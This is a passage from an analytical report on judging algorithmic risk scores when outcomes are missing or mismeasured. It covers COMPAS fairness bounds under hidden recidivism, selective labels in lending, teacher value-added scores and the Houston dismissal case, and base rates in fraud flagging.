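The actual false positive rate for white defendants thus lies between 0.04 and 0.29, and the actual false negative rate between 0.37 and 0.60. The rates for Black defendants, 0.45 and 0.28, are outside these ranges. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell likewise conclude that no arrangement of hidden recidivists would give the two groups equal error rates at this cut-off for a high score. Elsewhere their paper suggests that some arrangement could equalise each of the three measures, but on these figures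 only the positive predictive value can be equal.

In the example, both groups reoffend at the same rate, yet the gaps in error rates remain. This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, which is that the gaps might be a harmless by-product of different re-arrest rates. Defenders pointed out that a high score meant roughly the same for both groups, with positive predictive values of 0.59 and 0.63. When re-arrest rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot equalise both positive predictive value and error rates.

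One or both of the gaps must be at least as wide as the records suggest. White defendants without a re-arrest include both people who did not reoffend and hidden recidivists. The recorded false positive rate is therefore a weighted average of the true rate and the share of hidden recidivists who had high scores. If that share is above 23 percent, the true false positive rate is below 23 percent, and the gap with Black defendants is wider than recorded. By similar reasoning, the gap in false negative rates is wider than recorded if the share is below 52 percent. Every possible share meets at least one of these conditions, and shares between 23 and 52 percent meet both.

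The tipping points show that some conclusions are much more sensitive to hidden recidivism than others. The gap in false positive rates would close only if almost 30 percent of white defendants were hidden recidivists, all with low scores. No amount of hidden recidivism among white defendants would close the gap in false negative rates, because the white rate cannot fall below about 0.35. But if only about 1.3 percent of white defendants were hidden recidivists, all with high scores, the white positive predictive value would rise to 0.63, the same as the Black value, and any more would make it higher.

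Calibration is just as fragile. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race, and COMPAS passes a standard test of this for re-arrest. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell found that 20 hidden recidivists would be enough for COMPAS to fail the test if they all scored 8 out of 10. When they limited the hidden recidivists at each score to a tenth of the number re-arrested, 30 were enough. In another version of the test, COMPAS would fail for some arrangements of hidden recidivists at an α of 0.04 and for every arrangement at 0.07.

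Hidden recidivism can also explain an apparent bias. A risk score built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without arrest, the score would have passed the calibration test. They would make up 6.9 percent of all white reoffenders, so a small difference in the chance of arrest could account for the apparent bias. If a sentencing commission adjusted the score to correct for it, the adjustment might introduce a real bias.

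### Relaxing the two assumptions

The conclusion about error rates depends heavily on the assumption that police miss no Black reoffenders. If 12 percent of Black defendants are hidden recidivists too, their true false positive rate could be as low as 0.27 and the white rate as high as 0.29, so the gap might not exist. Under the same assumption, the Black false negative rate could be as high as 0.42 and the white rate as low as 0.37, so that gap might not exist either. The two gaps could not both disappear, because closing the false positive gap requires the hidden white recidivists to have low scores, while closing the false negative gap requires them to have high scores.

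Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell acknowledge in a supplement that the sign of the gap in false negative rates then depends on how many reoffenders the police miss in each group and what scores those people had. The result for α = 0.12 therefore shows only that extra hidden recidivism among white defendants cannot explain the gaps, not that the gaps would persist under every pattern of missed crimes.

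Wrongful arrests would also change the figures. If 20 of the 203 white defendants with high scores and a re-arrest were innocent, and police missed no reoffenders, the actual false positive rate would be 160 / 630, or 0.25, instead of 0.23. An analyst who thinks wrongful arrests are common would need a second parameter for them.

### Defending a range for α

Police files cannot supply α, but victim surveys can help because they include unreported crimes. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025), victims or others told the police about 73 percent of robberies, 69 percent of aggravated assaults, 40 percent of simple assaults and 24 percent of rapes and sexual assaults.

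In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) combined this national survey with police data on violent crime. They used the survey to estimate the chance that someone reports a crime with given characteristics, such as its type, the victim's injuries and the ages of those involved. They then weighted each crime in the police data by one divided by that chance. For example, if the chance is 40 percent, each recorded assault counts as 2.5 assaults.

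By one estimate, police learn of about half of violent offences and make an arrest for about one in five. The estimate assumes that crimes with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to be reported in both sources, and that police record every crime they learn of.

An arrest rate per offence is still not α, which counts people. Someone who commits many offences has many chances to be caught. Suppose each offence carries a separate 20 percent chance of arrest, and police re-arrest 39 percent of a group:

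| Offences per reoffender | Share of reoffenders who escape arrest | Share of the group who reoffend | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 80% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 33% | 58% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 11% | 44% | 0.05 |

The survey does not show how many offences each reoffender commits, so α could lie anywhere in a wide range. An analyst could narrow that range with studies in which people report their own offending.

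The racial comparison depends on how much the chance of arrest per offence differs between the groups. If 58 percent of each group reoffend, and each reoffender commits five offences, a 20 percent chance of arrest per offence would produce the recorded re-arrest rate of 39 percent for white defendants. The 51 percent rate for Black defendants would require a chance of about 34 percent. So an α of 0.12 would require police to be about 1.7 times as likely to make an arrest when the offender is Black.

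Whether this is credible depends on the crime. For drug offences, Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell cite surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the 2023 analysis found that arrests were slightly more common when the offender was white, and that the differences were mostly small after adjusting for the type of crime and for unreported crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* also found that arrest rates for assault and robbery were generally higher for white offenders. An α of 0.12 is therefore easier to defend for a score that mainly predicts arrests for minor offences than for one that predicts violence, where α might even be negative. But victim surveys cannot provide direct evidence on drug offences, which usually have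 no victim to interview.

### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Selective labels need a different parameter. A bank can observe defaults only among people it lent to, and the applicants it turned down may have been riskier in ways its database does not show.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit how much the missing outcomes can differ from the recorded ones. Among applicants with features x, let μ₁(x) be the default rate of those who received loans and π₀(x) the share who did not. The analyst assumes that the default rate of people without loans would have been between L and U times μ₁(x). The default rate for all applicants with those features, μ\*(x), then satisfies:

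μ₁(x)[1 + π₀(x)(L − 1)] ≤ μ\*(x) ≤ μ₁(x)[1 + π₀(x)(U − 1)]

Suppose a bank lends to 300 of 1,000 similar applicants, and 10 percent of the borrowers default. If the other 700 would have defaulted at between one and two times that rate (L = 1 and U = 2), the default rate for all 1,000 is between 10 and 17 percent. If L and U are both 1, the other 700 would have defaulted at the same rate as the borrowers, and the overall rate is 10 percent.

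This parameter limits the outcomes, whereas Rosenbaum's limits the hidden influences on a decision. Rambachan and colleagues argue that outcomes are easier to reason about than hidden influences when many judges, doctors or loan officers made the past decisions, each for their own reasons.

They applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded about a third of them. They trained a credit score on funded loans and kept L at 1. If unfunded applicants were just like funded ones, the score's AUC would be 0.637. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as funded ones, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705.

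The choice also affected individual applicants. The team built a second score that allowed unfunded applicants to be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, the two scores would lead to different decisions for 10.1 percent of all applicants.

The original score appeared to be less accurate for applicants with below-median incomes, with a mean squared error of 0.169 compared with 0.136 for everyone else. This gap could disappear only if some unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones (a tipping point of U = 1.69). Both errors are surprisingly large, since only 2 percent of funded loans defaulted and forecasting 2 percent for everyone would give an error of about 0.02. The result is therefore more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about the bank's lending.

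Random assignment can help justify L and U. Suppose courts assign defendants to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90 percent of their defendants, and police re-arrest 18 percent of everyone assigned to that judge. If the judge had released the other 10 percent too, police would have re-arrested between none and all of them, for a total of 18 to 28 percent. Because assignment is random, the same range applies to defendants as a whole.

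The strict judge's defendants are the same kind of people, so this range applies to them too. That judge releases half of them, and police re-arrest 8 percent of everyone assigned to the judge, which is 16 percent of those released. For the overall rate to be between 18 and 28 percent, the detained half would have to be re-arrested at a rate of 20 to 40 percent if released. That makes them between 1.25 and 2.5 times as likely to be re-arrested as the defendants the judge released. The analyst has calculated L and U instead of guessing them, but has to assume that the judges affect re-arrest only through the decision to release. The result covers only re-arrest, so hidden recidivism would need its own parameter.

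### Comparing two rules when labels are missing

An agency often needs to know only whether one decision rule is better than another. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that this can be easier to establish than the accuracy of either rule. They place no restriction on the missing outcomes.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases, and 400 have no recorded outcome. Without further assumptions, the error rate of any rule is uncertain by 40 percentage points. Now suppose an alternative rule disagrees with the current one in only 100 cases, of which 80 have recorded outcomes. The alternative is right in 60 of those 80 cases and the current rule in 20. Even if the current rule is right in all 20 disputed cases without outcomes, it is right in only 40 of the 100, and the alternative in 60. The alternative therefore makes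 at least 20 fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes are, because the cases on which the rules agree affect both equally.

The general result extends this to two groups. The analyst fills in every missing outcome with the current rule's decision, which is the most favourable assumption for that rule. If an alternative still makes fewer errors in both groups, without widening the gap in how often each group receives the decision, it does so whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu and colleagues also prove that whenever the current rule fails their test, a single alternative improves on it in this way.

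Such a finding could matter in court, because US employment law can prohibit a selection procedure if an alternative would serve the employer equally well with less discriminatory impact. But the theorem has no published application yet, and it requires records of both kinds of outcome for every type of case. It also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. If police miss many reoffenders in one neighbourhood, the 80 recorded cases could favour the wrong rule.

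### Several errors at once

Real data usually have more than one of these problems. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) looked for three types of bias in benchmark datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. The first is outcome measurement error, which they call proxy bias. The second is selection bias, which includes selective labels. The third arises when an organisation's other policies affect the outcome. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes that group more likely to default.

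They report that all 14 datasets had at least one of these biases and about 60 percent had all three. Proxy bias affected 69 percent. The exact number of datasets is unclear, since an appendix classifies only 12 and most of the percentages fit a total of 13. In the appendix, 9 of the 12 have proxy bias and 8 have all three biases. These classifications are the researchers' own judgements about how someone would use the data.

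Deriving a new formula for every combination of biases would be slow, so Fawkes and colleagues use an optimisation program instead. The analyst draws a diagram of which variables affect which and sets a limit on each bias, and the program finds the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure that fit the data. For proxy bias, the limit is on the share of cases in which the proxy differs from the target. Given the assumptions behind the COMPAS bounds, the program reproduced those bounds.

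They then tested a model trained on census data to satisfy equalised odds, meaning that false positive and false negative rates are the same in both groups. With up to 5 percent of labels wrong and 5 percent of the population missing, the true gap in error rates could have been as small as zero or as large as the measure allows.

Such small errors can matter this much because in the worst case they all fall in one small group. Suppose that women recorded as having high incomes make up 4 percent of a dataset, and that a model correctly identifies half of them. Their recorded false negative rate is 50 percent. The true rate would be 100 percent if all the women the model identified actually had low incomes, and zero if all the women it missed did. Either change affects only 2 percent of the labels.

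On average across the datasets, demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in each group, was the most robust measure. Predictive parity, which requires predictions to be equally reliable in each group, was the most fragile. Equalised odds and its two component error rates were in between. The order differed on some datasets. For example, parity in false negative rates was among the most fragile measures on the German credit and law-school data.

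Demographic parity is robust to proxy bias because its calculation doesn't use outcomes. An agency that adopted it for this reason could still make far more errors about one group, as the bank did when it accepted equal shares of men and women.

Group membership can be uncertain too. US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so auditors often infer it from surnames and addresses. Suppose white customers pay an average of $1,000 for insurance and Black customers $1,200. If 30 percent of the people whom an auditor classifies as Black are white, the average for that group will be $1,140, and the $200 gap will look like $140 even if everyone classified as white is white. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that mixing groups tends to make disparities look smaller. But the errors also vary with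 a neighbourhood's racial make-up and income, which can make a disparity look larger. An audit that relies on inferred race and a proxy outcome needs a sensitivity parameter for each.

### Wide bounds

Critics can reasonably object that these methods often give ranges too wide to use. With an α of 0.12, the AUC of COMPAS for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, which is nearly useless, to 0.84, which is very good.

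The bounds are wide partly because they allow for arrangements that are possible but unlikely. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) points out that the worst case in Rosenbaum's method can require hidden bias to line up almost perfectly with the outcomes. Similarly, the COMPAS bounds are reached only if all the hidden recidivists have low scores or all have high scores. When Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell simulated several ways the chance of arrest might vary with risk, the hidden recidivists were spread across the scores. They accept that their worst cases are probably too pessimistic.

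An analyst can narrow the bounds by assuming that police miss white reoffenders with low and high scores at the same rate. The false negative rate is then the recorded 0.48, and the false positive rate at an α of 0.12 is 0.16, as shown in the third column of the COMPAS table. But the assumption is doubtful, since police may watch people with long criminal records more closely, and such people tend to have high scores. The hidden recidivists would then have mostly low scores, and the true false negative rate for white defendants would be above 0.48.

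Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can make a sensitivity analysis dangerously misleading, because the narrow range of results looks like evidence of robustness. Like Molinari, they recommend starting with few assumptions and adding more step by step.

The width of the bounds also depends on the question. The same assumptions that leave the AUC of COMPAS almost unknown are enough to establish that its error rates differ between white and Black defendants. An analyst who wants a usable answer may therefore do better to ask a comparative question than to add an indefensible assumption.

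### Choosing the parameter's range

Another objection is that the analyst chooses how large a violation to consider. An agency that wants to defend its tool can stop at an α of 0.01, and a critic can go up to 0.30.

A tipping point partly avoids this problem, because the analyst can calculate it without choosing a range. The agency and its critic can agree that 13 hidden recidivists per 1,000 would equalise the positive predictive values and then argue about whether that many exist. However, a tipping point based on the worst arrangement can make a conclusion look weaker than it is. It is unlikely that all 20 hidden recidivists in the calibration test would score exactly 8. It is fairer to report both the α at which a conclusion fails for some arrangements and the α at which it fails for all of them, as with 0.04 and 0.07 for COMPAS.

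Recorded variables can also provide a benchmark for hidden ones. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) describes leaving out one recorded variable at a time and measuring how much worse the model becomes. If leaving out income reduces the explained variation in default by an amount equal to 5 percent of the variation left unexplained, the analyst can ask whether any unrecorded factor is likely to matter more than income.

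This works best for hidden confounding, where the unrecorded factor may resemble a recorded one. It helps less with α, because no recorded variable shows what happens when police miss a crime. For that, an analyst needs outside evidence, such as victim surveys or a comparison of cities with different levels of policing. As with synthetic experiments, both sides should agree on a plausible range before they see the result.

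## Teacher value-added scores, a case with all three kinds of evidence

A teacher value-added score is an estimate of how much a teacher raises pupils' test results. Researchers have compared these scores with other measures, tested them on simulated pupils and calculated how often they mislead. They have also run an experiment that comes close to a direct check. The results mattered because many US states passed laws between 2010 and 2015 requiring teacher evaluations to include objective measures such as test scores (Education Week, 2017). Houston used value-added scores to decide which teachers to dismiss.

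A value-added score is meant to estimate how much more or less a teacher's pupils learned than they would have with an average teacher. No school can record this difference, because nobody sees how the same class would have done with someone else.

### The model and its assumption

Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013), in *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, use a typical model:

Sᵢₜ = βXᵢₜ + γX̄ⱼₜ + θSᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + λS̄ⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + εᵢₜ

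Sᵢₜ is pupil i's test score in year t, and Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the pupil's score a year earlier. Xᵢₜ contains characteristics such as race, poverty and whether the pupil is learning English. The terms with bars are averages over teacher j's pupils and account for the influence of classmates. The remaining term, εᵢₜ, is how much better or worse the pupil did than similar pupils elsewhere in the district.

A teacher's value-added is the average of εᵢₜ over the class, measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores. If a class's predicted average is 0.10 and its actual average is 0.25, the teacher's value-added is 0.15.

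Some of that 0.15 is luck, so Kane and colleagues shrank each estimate towards zero before using it to predict the teacher's results with other pupils. They found how much to shrink by checking how well one year's estimates predicted another's. For maths in grades 4 and 5, they multiplied each estimate by about 0.4, which turns 0.15 into 0.06.

The model assumes that no factor left out of the equation both affects pupils' progress and differs systematically between teachers' classes. If a principal always gives one teacher the pupils whose parents pay for tutors, that teacher's score will include the effect of the tutoring.

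### Agreement with observers and pupils

The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, collected several measures of the same teachers in six large school districts. Nearly 3,000 teachers volunteered. Trained observers scored videos of their lessons, and pupils answered surveys about the teachers. Pupils took the state test and a second test with open-ended questions.

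An unruly class could lower both the observer's score and the test results, so the two measures could agree for reasons unrelated to the teacher. Kane and Staiger (2012), in *Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, therefore compared observations of a teacher with one group of pupils to the test gains of another group taught by the same teacher. In maths, scores from four observation instruments had correlations of between 0.09 and 0.27 with the test gains of the teacher's pupils in the previous year.

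These correlations are low partly because all the measures are noisy. The project's value-added estimates correlated 0.48 from one year to the next in maths and 0.20 in English. If the errors in different years are unrelated, the correlation between one year's estimate and the teacher's lasting value-added is the square root of those figures, or 0.69 and 0.45. But a teacher who gets the same kind of unusual pupils every year will have the same error every year, and the formula will count that error as part of the teacher's lasting effect. Kane and Staiger call the lasting part "underlying" value-added and warn that this does not mean "true".

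Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013), in *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching*, estimated how strongly the lasting parts of the measures correlate once the noise is gone:

| | Elementary maths | Elementary English | Middle school maths | Middle school English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-added and classroom observation | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Value-added and pupil survey | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
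| Value-added on the state test and on the second test | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Two observation instruments | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

All the correlations are positive, which is some evidence that the measures capture the same thing. But the only high ones are between two observation instruments, which observers used to score videos of the same lessons. Campbell and Fiske found the same pattern in psychology, where sharing a method often raised correlations more than sharing a trait did.

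The results for the two tests are the biggest problem for value-added scores. Both sets of scores come from the same kind of model, yet a teacher who is good at raising results on the state test is often not especially good at raising them on the other. Measurement error cannot explain this if the correction for noise is right. More likely, the tests measure different kinds of learning, in which case a teacher has no single "effect on learning" to estimate.

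Mihaly and colleagues conclude that the measures share a common component but also differ substantially. Rothstein and Mathis (2013), in *Review of Two Culminating Reports from the MET Project*, argue that each measure captures a distinct part of teaching, so a district has to decide which parts it values before it can combine the measures.

### Next year's teacher and this year's gains

A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what pupils learned in fourth grade, so fourth-grade gains can serve as a negative control. *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (Rothstein, 2010) used this control to test three common value-added models. Fourth-grade gains differed between fifth-grade classrooms almost as much as fifth-grade gains did. Taken literally, the models implied that teachers had large effects on pupils they had not yet taught.

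The obvious explanation is that schools do not assign pupils to classes at random. Pupils who make unusually large gains in one year tend to make smaller gains in the next, so a teacher whose new class is full of such pupils may look ineffective.

In *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"*, Goldhaber and Chaplin reply that the test finds large "effects" of future teachers even when pupils are assigned to classes at random. They also show that sorting does not bias the scores if a school sorts pupils only by last year's results and the model adjusts for those results correctly. The test can also go wrong when the model misdescribes how long the benefits of earlier teaching last. Rothstein's finding was therefore good evidence of sorting, but it did not show how much the sorting distorted teachers' scores.

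Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff looked for that distortion in the school and tax records of more than a million children. Parents' income, which the value-added model did not include, explained almost none of the differences in teachers' scores. They also examined how test results changed when teachers moved between schools or grades. If value-added reflects teaching, results should rise by as much as the score predicts when a high-scoring teacher arrives. The actual change was about 97 percent of the predicted change.

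Rothstein repeated the analysis with data from North Carolina and got a similar figure. But when high-scoring teachers arrived, the pupils they were about to teach also tended to have better earlier results, so some of the improvement may have come from the pupils. After adjusting for this, Rothstein estimated in 2017 that the variance of the bias was 10 to 35 percent as large as the variance of teachers' true effects. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff largely agreed with the numbers but argued that the earlier results were not a valid control, because they partly came from the same classes as the value-added estimates.

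In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (2021), Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues applied value-added models to the heights of New York City pupils, an outcome that is easier to defend as a control. Teachers' apparent effects on height varied nearly as much as their effects on test scores. Most of the variation in height effects was noise and not the result of sorting, so the finding provides little evidence about the bias that Rothstein and Chetty argued over. It does show how easily a model can produce large differences between teachers by chance.

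### Simulated classrooms

Cassandra Guarino, Mark Reckase and Jeffrey Wooldridge simulated pupils and teachers, setting each teacher's true effect in advance. They varied how schools grouped pupils into classes and matched classes to teachers, then applied several common value-added methods. No method was accurate under every assignment rule, but a regression that adjusts for each pupil's score from the previous year was the most robust.

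To see why the rule matters, suppose that 80 percent of the variance in test scores reflects ability and the rest is luck on the day. Two teachers are equally good, but one has a stronger class, which averaged 0.5 last year, and the other has a weaker class, which averaged −0.5.

If the principal formed the classes by last year's scores, the stronger class contains many pupils who were lucky last year. Its average will fall from 0.5 to 0.4 this year, and the weaker class's will rise from −0.5 to −0.4. A method that subtracts last year's score from this year's gives the teacher of the stronger class −0.1 and the other teacher 0.1. A regression predicts that pupils will keep 80 percent of last year's advantage or disadvantage, and correctly gives both teachers zero.

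Now suppose the principal knows the pupils well and forms the classes by ability. Luck averages out within each class, so the classes will average 0.5 and −0.5 again. Subtraction gives the right answer. The regression still predicts 0.4 and −0.4, so it attributes 0.1 of the pupils' own ability to the teacher of the stronger class.

| How the principal forms classes | Gap between teachers by subtraction | Gap between teachers by regression |
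|---|---|---|
| By last year's scores | −0.20 | 0 |
| By ability | 0 | 0.20 |

The true gap is zero in every case. An error of 0.20 is serious because it exceeds the standard deviation of teachers' lasting effects in maths, which Kane and colleagues estimated at 0.16 to 0.18. Real principals probably use a mixture of scores, personal knowledge and requests from parents, so a district would have to study its own schools to learn which error to expect.

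### How often the score would be wrong

Teacher rankings depend heavily on what a district wants to predict. Mihaly and colleagues used the same data to build one combined measure that predicts value-added on the state test and another that predicts classroom observation scores. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.26 to 0.50, so a teacher near the top of one ranking could easily be in the middle of the other.

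Even a district that cares only about state tests will often misjudge individual teachers. Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang calculated in 2010 how often a district would err when comparing a teacher with the average. With three years of data, it would wrongly single out about a quarter of average teachers and overlook about a quarter of teachers whose pupils were roughly three or four months of learning away from the average. With one year of data, both error rates would be about 35 percent.

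The year-to-year correlations from the Measures of Effective Teaching project can show how much of the problem comes from noise and how much from sorting. The calculation below assumes that effects and errors are normally distributed, and that any lasting bias is unrelated to how good the teacher is. This bias is the sensitivity parameter, with a range taken from Rothstein's 2017 estimate.

| Variance of the bias, relative to that of true effects | Maths teachers on the wrong side of average | English teachers on the wrong side of average |
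|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 35% |
| 10% | 27% | 36% |
| 35% | 30% | 37% |

The bias that Rothstein and Chetty disagree about therefore accounts for at most about four percentage points of the error rate in maths, and noise accounts for the other 26. More years of data would reduce the noise but not the bias. These figures are averages over all teachers, though, and the bias could be much larger for someone who always teaches an unusual group, such as pupils who are new to English.

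### A test by random assignment

Random assignment removes the main source of doubt because it does not systematically favour any teacher. In 2010 the Measures of Effective Teaching project asked schools to draw up class lists for groups of teachers in the same grade and subject. Researchers then randomly assigned the lists to the 1,181 participating teachers in grades 4 to 8. The researchers had already predicted each teacher's results from the previous year's value-added, lesson observations and pupil surveys.

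Many pupils did not stay with the teacher the researchers assigned them; the share who did ranged from 27 percent in Memphis to 66 percent in Dallas. Comparing pupils by the teacher they ended up with would have reintroduced the sorting, so Kane and colleagues compared them by the teacher they were assigned and then scaled up the result. For example, suppose pupils assigned to a teacher with a prediction 0.10 higher ended up, on average, with one whose prediction was 0.03 higher. If they also scored 0.03 higher on the test, the actual difference equals the predicted one, and their ratio is 1.

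The estimated ratio was 0.955 for both subjects together (95 percent interval 0.71 to 1.20), 1.04 for maths, and 0.70 for English (interval 0.28 to 1.11). On average, the predictions for maths were about right, while those for English might have been right or might have greatly overstated the differences between teachers.

The experiment also showed which adjustments mattered. The ratio fell to 0.23 when the team did not adjust for pupils' earlier scores and characteristics, and was 0.43 when they adjusted for these but did not shrink the value-added scores. A district that published unshrunk scores would therefore have overstated the differences between its teachers by a factor of about two. This would not change the order of teachers within one subject, but it could change the order if the district ranked maths and English teachers together.

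Pupils whose teachers had higher predicted gains on the state test also did better on the second set of tests, by about 0.7 for each unit of predicted gain. This makes it less likely that those teachers were only coaching pupils for the state test.

Rothstein and Mathis accept that the findings generally support value-added as a measure of teachers' effects on the tests in question. Their main objection is that the experiment left out the teachers most likely to have biased scores. Principals had to regard every teacher in a group as able to take any of its classes, which tended to exclude specialists. In Denver, some groups mixed teachers certified to teach Spanish-speaking pupils with others who were not, so the schools could not follow the random lists. The experiment also moved pupils only within schools, so it provides no evidence about comparisons between teachers at different schools,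 which districts make all the time.

Predictions can have a ratio near 1 and still be imprecise. Predictions from lesson observations alone had a ratio of 0.81, which was also statistically compatible with 1, even though observations are only weakly related to a teacher's test results. Predictions from a weak measure can be right on average if the analyst shrinks them enough toward the mean. Kane and colleagues note that some teachers in the bottom tenth of predictions saw larger gains than teachers with higher predictions, and warn anyone making high-stakes decisions to expect such errors.

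### Dismissals in Houston

The Houston school district began rating teachers by value-added scores in the 2011–12 school year. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to get an index. Teachers with an index below −2 were rated "well below" average, and those between −2 and −1 were rated "below".

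Dividing by the standard error guards against chance, but it makes the label depend on the precision of the estimate as well as the size of the teacher's effect. If two teachers fall 1.5 points short and their standard errors are 1.0 and 0.7, their indices are −1.5 and −2.1. The second teacher gets the worse label because the estimate is more precise, perhaps from having more pupils.

In 2012 the district made low value-added a reason not to renew a contract and set a goal of retaining no more than 15 percent of the teachers rated ineffective. Its monitoring system defined "ineffective" as an index of −2 or lower. In each of the following years with reported figures, between 20 and 25 percent of the teachers rated ineffective left. The district said it never dismissed anyone for low scores alone, but the court found that the record indicated otherwise.

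The teachers also alleged that the district told supervisors to bring their classroom ratings into line with the value-added scores. The district denied this, and the court found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. If the allegation was true, agreement between the two measures in Houston can't count as convergent evidence, because the ratings were not independent of the scores.

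The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district. Rothstein testified for the teachers, and Kane and Friedman for the district, according to *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017). The district asked the judge, Stephen Smith, to reject the claims without a trial. In May 2017 he refused to do this for one claim, which was that the district had denied teachers a fair chance to contest their dismissal.

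SAS kept its software and formulas secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. Rothstein could not reproduce the scores despite having far more access than a teacher would. The district also told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' results. Smith concluded that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

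In this part of the ruling, Smith defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly from the right data. Smith treated whether the scores measured effective teaching as a separate question, and the teachers lost on it. They argued that the scores were so biased and unstable that using them was irrational, but the constitutional standard allows a government to use "blunt tools", and Rothstein had agreed under questioning that EVAAS scores correlate with teachers' effects on test results. Smith did not have to decide whether the scores were valid enough to justify dismissing anyone.

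The case did not go to trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge, according to a union press release in Ravitch's *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017). American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees. The district had already let its contract with SAS end in 2016.

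The number of states requiring teacher evaluations to include pupils' growth fell from 43 in 2015 to 30 in 2022, according to the National Council on Teacher Quality. A national study by Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues found that the evaluation reforms had, on average, no detectable effect on pupils' achievement. The study evaluated the policies as states carried them out, and weak policies could have failed even with a perfect measure.

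### Averages and individual teachers

The evidence is strong enough for some uses of value-added scores. Suppose a district identifies 100 elementary maths teachers whose predicted effect, after shrinking, is 0.10 below average, which would put each of them in roughly the bottom fifth. If the random-assignment result applies to this district, their pupils will on average score about 0.10 lower than the pupils of average teachers in the same schools. The district could reasonably offer the whole group extra training and use changes in the group's average to judge whether it worked.

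Dismissal requires a conclusion about each person. With a standard deviation of 0.17 for true effects and a shrinkage factor of 0.4, the 95 percent range for the true effect of a teacher in this group is −0.36 to 0.16. Even if sorting causes no bias, about 22 of the 100 teachers are better than average. With access to SAS's formulas, those 22 teachers could check the calculation for mistakes, but a correctly calculated score would still rank them too low. To find them, the district would need other evidence, such as several more years of results or observations by people who had not seen the scores.

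## What high-stakes automated decisions require of such evidence

A school district can calculate that about 22 of 100 low-scoring teachers are better than average without knowing which ones. Every tool that makes errors leaves a similar gap between what an agency knows about a group and what it knows about a person, and that gap can be much wider than the tool's error rates suggest.

Suppose a benefits agency runs a fraud classifier on 10,000 claims. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.9. The reliability of its flags depends on how common fraud is:

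| | If 20% of claims are fraudulent | If 2% of claims are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 1,600 of 2,000 | 160 of 200 |
| Honest claims flagged | 800 of 8,000 | 980 of 9,800 |
| Share of flagged claims that are honest | 33% | 86% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns. In the second, honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so a 10 percent error rate among them produces far more flags than the frauds do. With prevalence θ, true positive rate a and true negative rate b, the share of flags that are wrong is:

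(1 − θ)(1 − b) / [θa + (1 − θ)(1 − b)]

An agency that knew both rates could still correct the 1,140 flags in the second column and estimate the prevalence of fraud at exactly 2 percent, although most of the people flagged are honest. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) note in *Against Predictive Optimization* that social scientists often use proxies too, but mostly to study aggregates. A mismatch between proxy and target can do far more damage when the proxy is used to make a decision about one person.

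Reliable accusations require very precise knowledge of the error rates. If 2 percent of claims are fraudulent, the true negative rate must be about 99.9 percent for 95 percent of the flags to be right. At 99 percent, 38 percent of the flags would be wrong. Estimates made without labels are rarely precise enough to distinguish 99 percent from 99.9 percent. In the study of melioidosis tests, one test's estimated true negative rate moved by 14 percentage points when the analysts changed their assumption about shared errors.

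Agencies also learn about only some of their errors. If a court releases someone who reoffends, an arrest may reveal the mistake. If it detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble, no later event can show this. In a benefits office, an honest claimant may appeal against a refusal, but a successful fraudster will not report an overpayment. If an agency retrains its model on its past decisions, the model will learn to repeat the mistakes nobody discovered.

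### The argument for using the tool anyway

Agencies still have to act, and a defender of a tool can make a serious argument from that fact:

1. Someone has to make the decision, with or without a tool.
2. The alternative is human judgement, which concerns the same unobserved target and is no better validated.
3. The model has passed the checks that are available.
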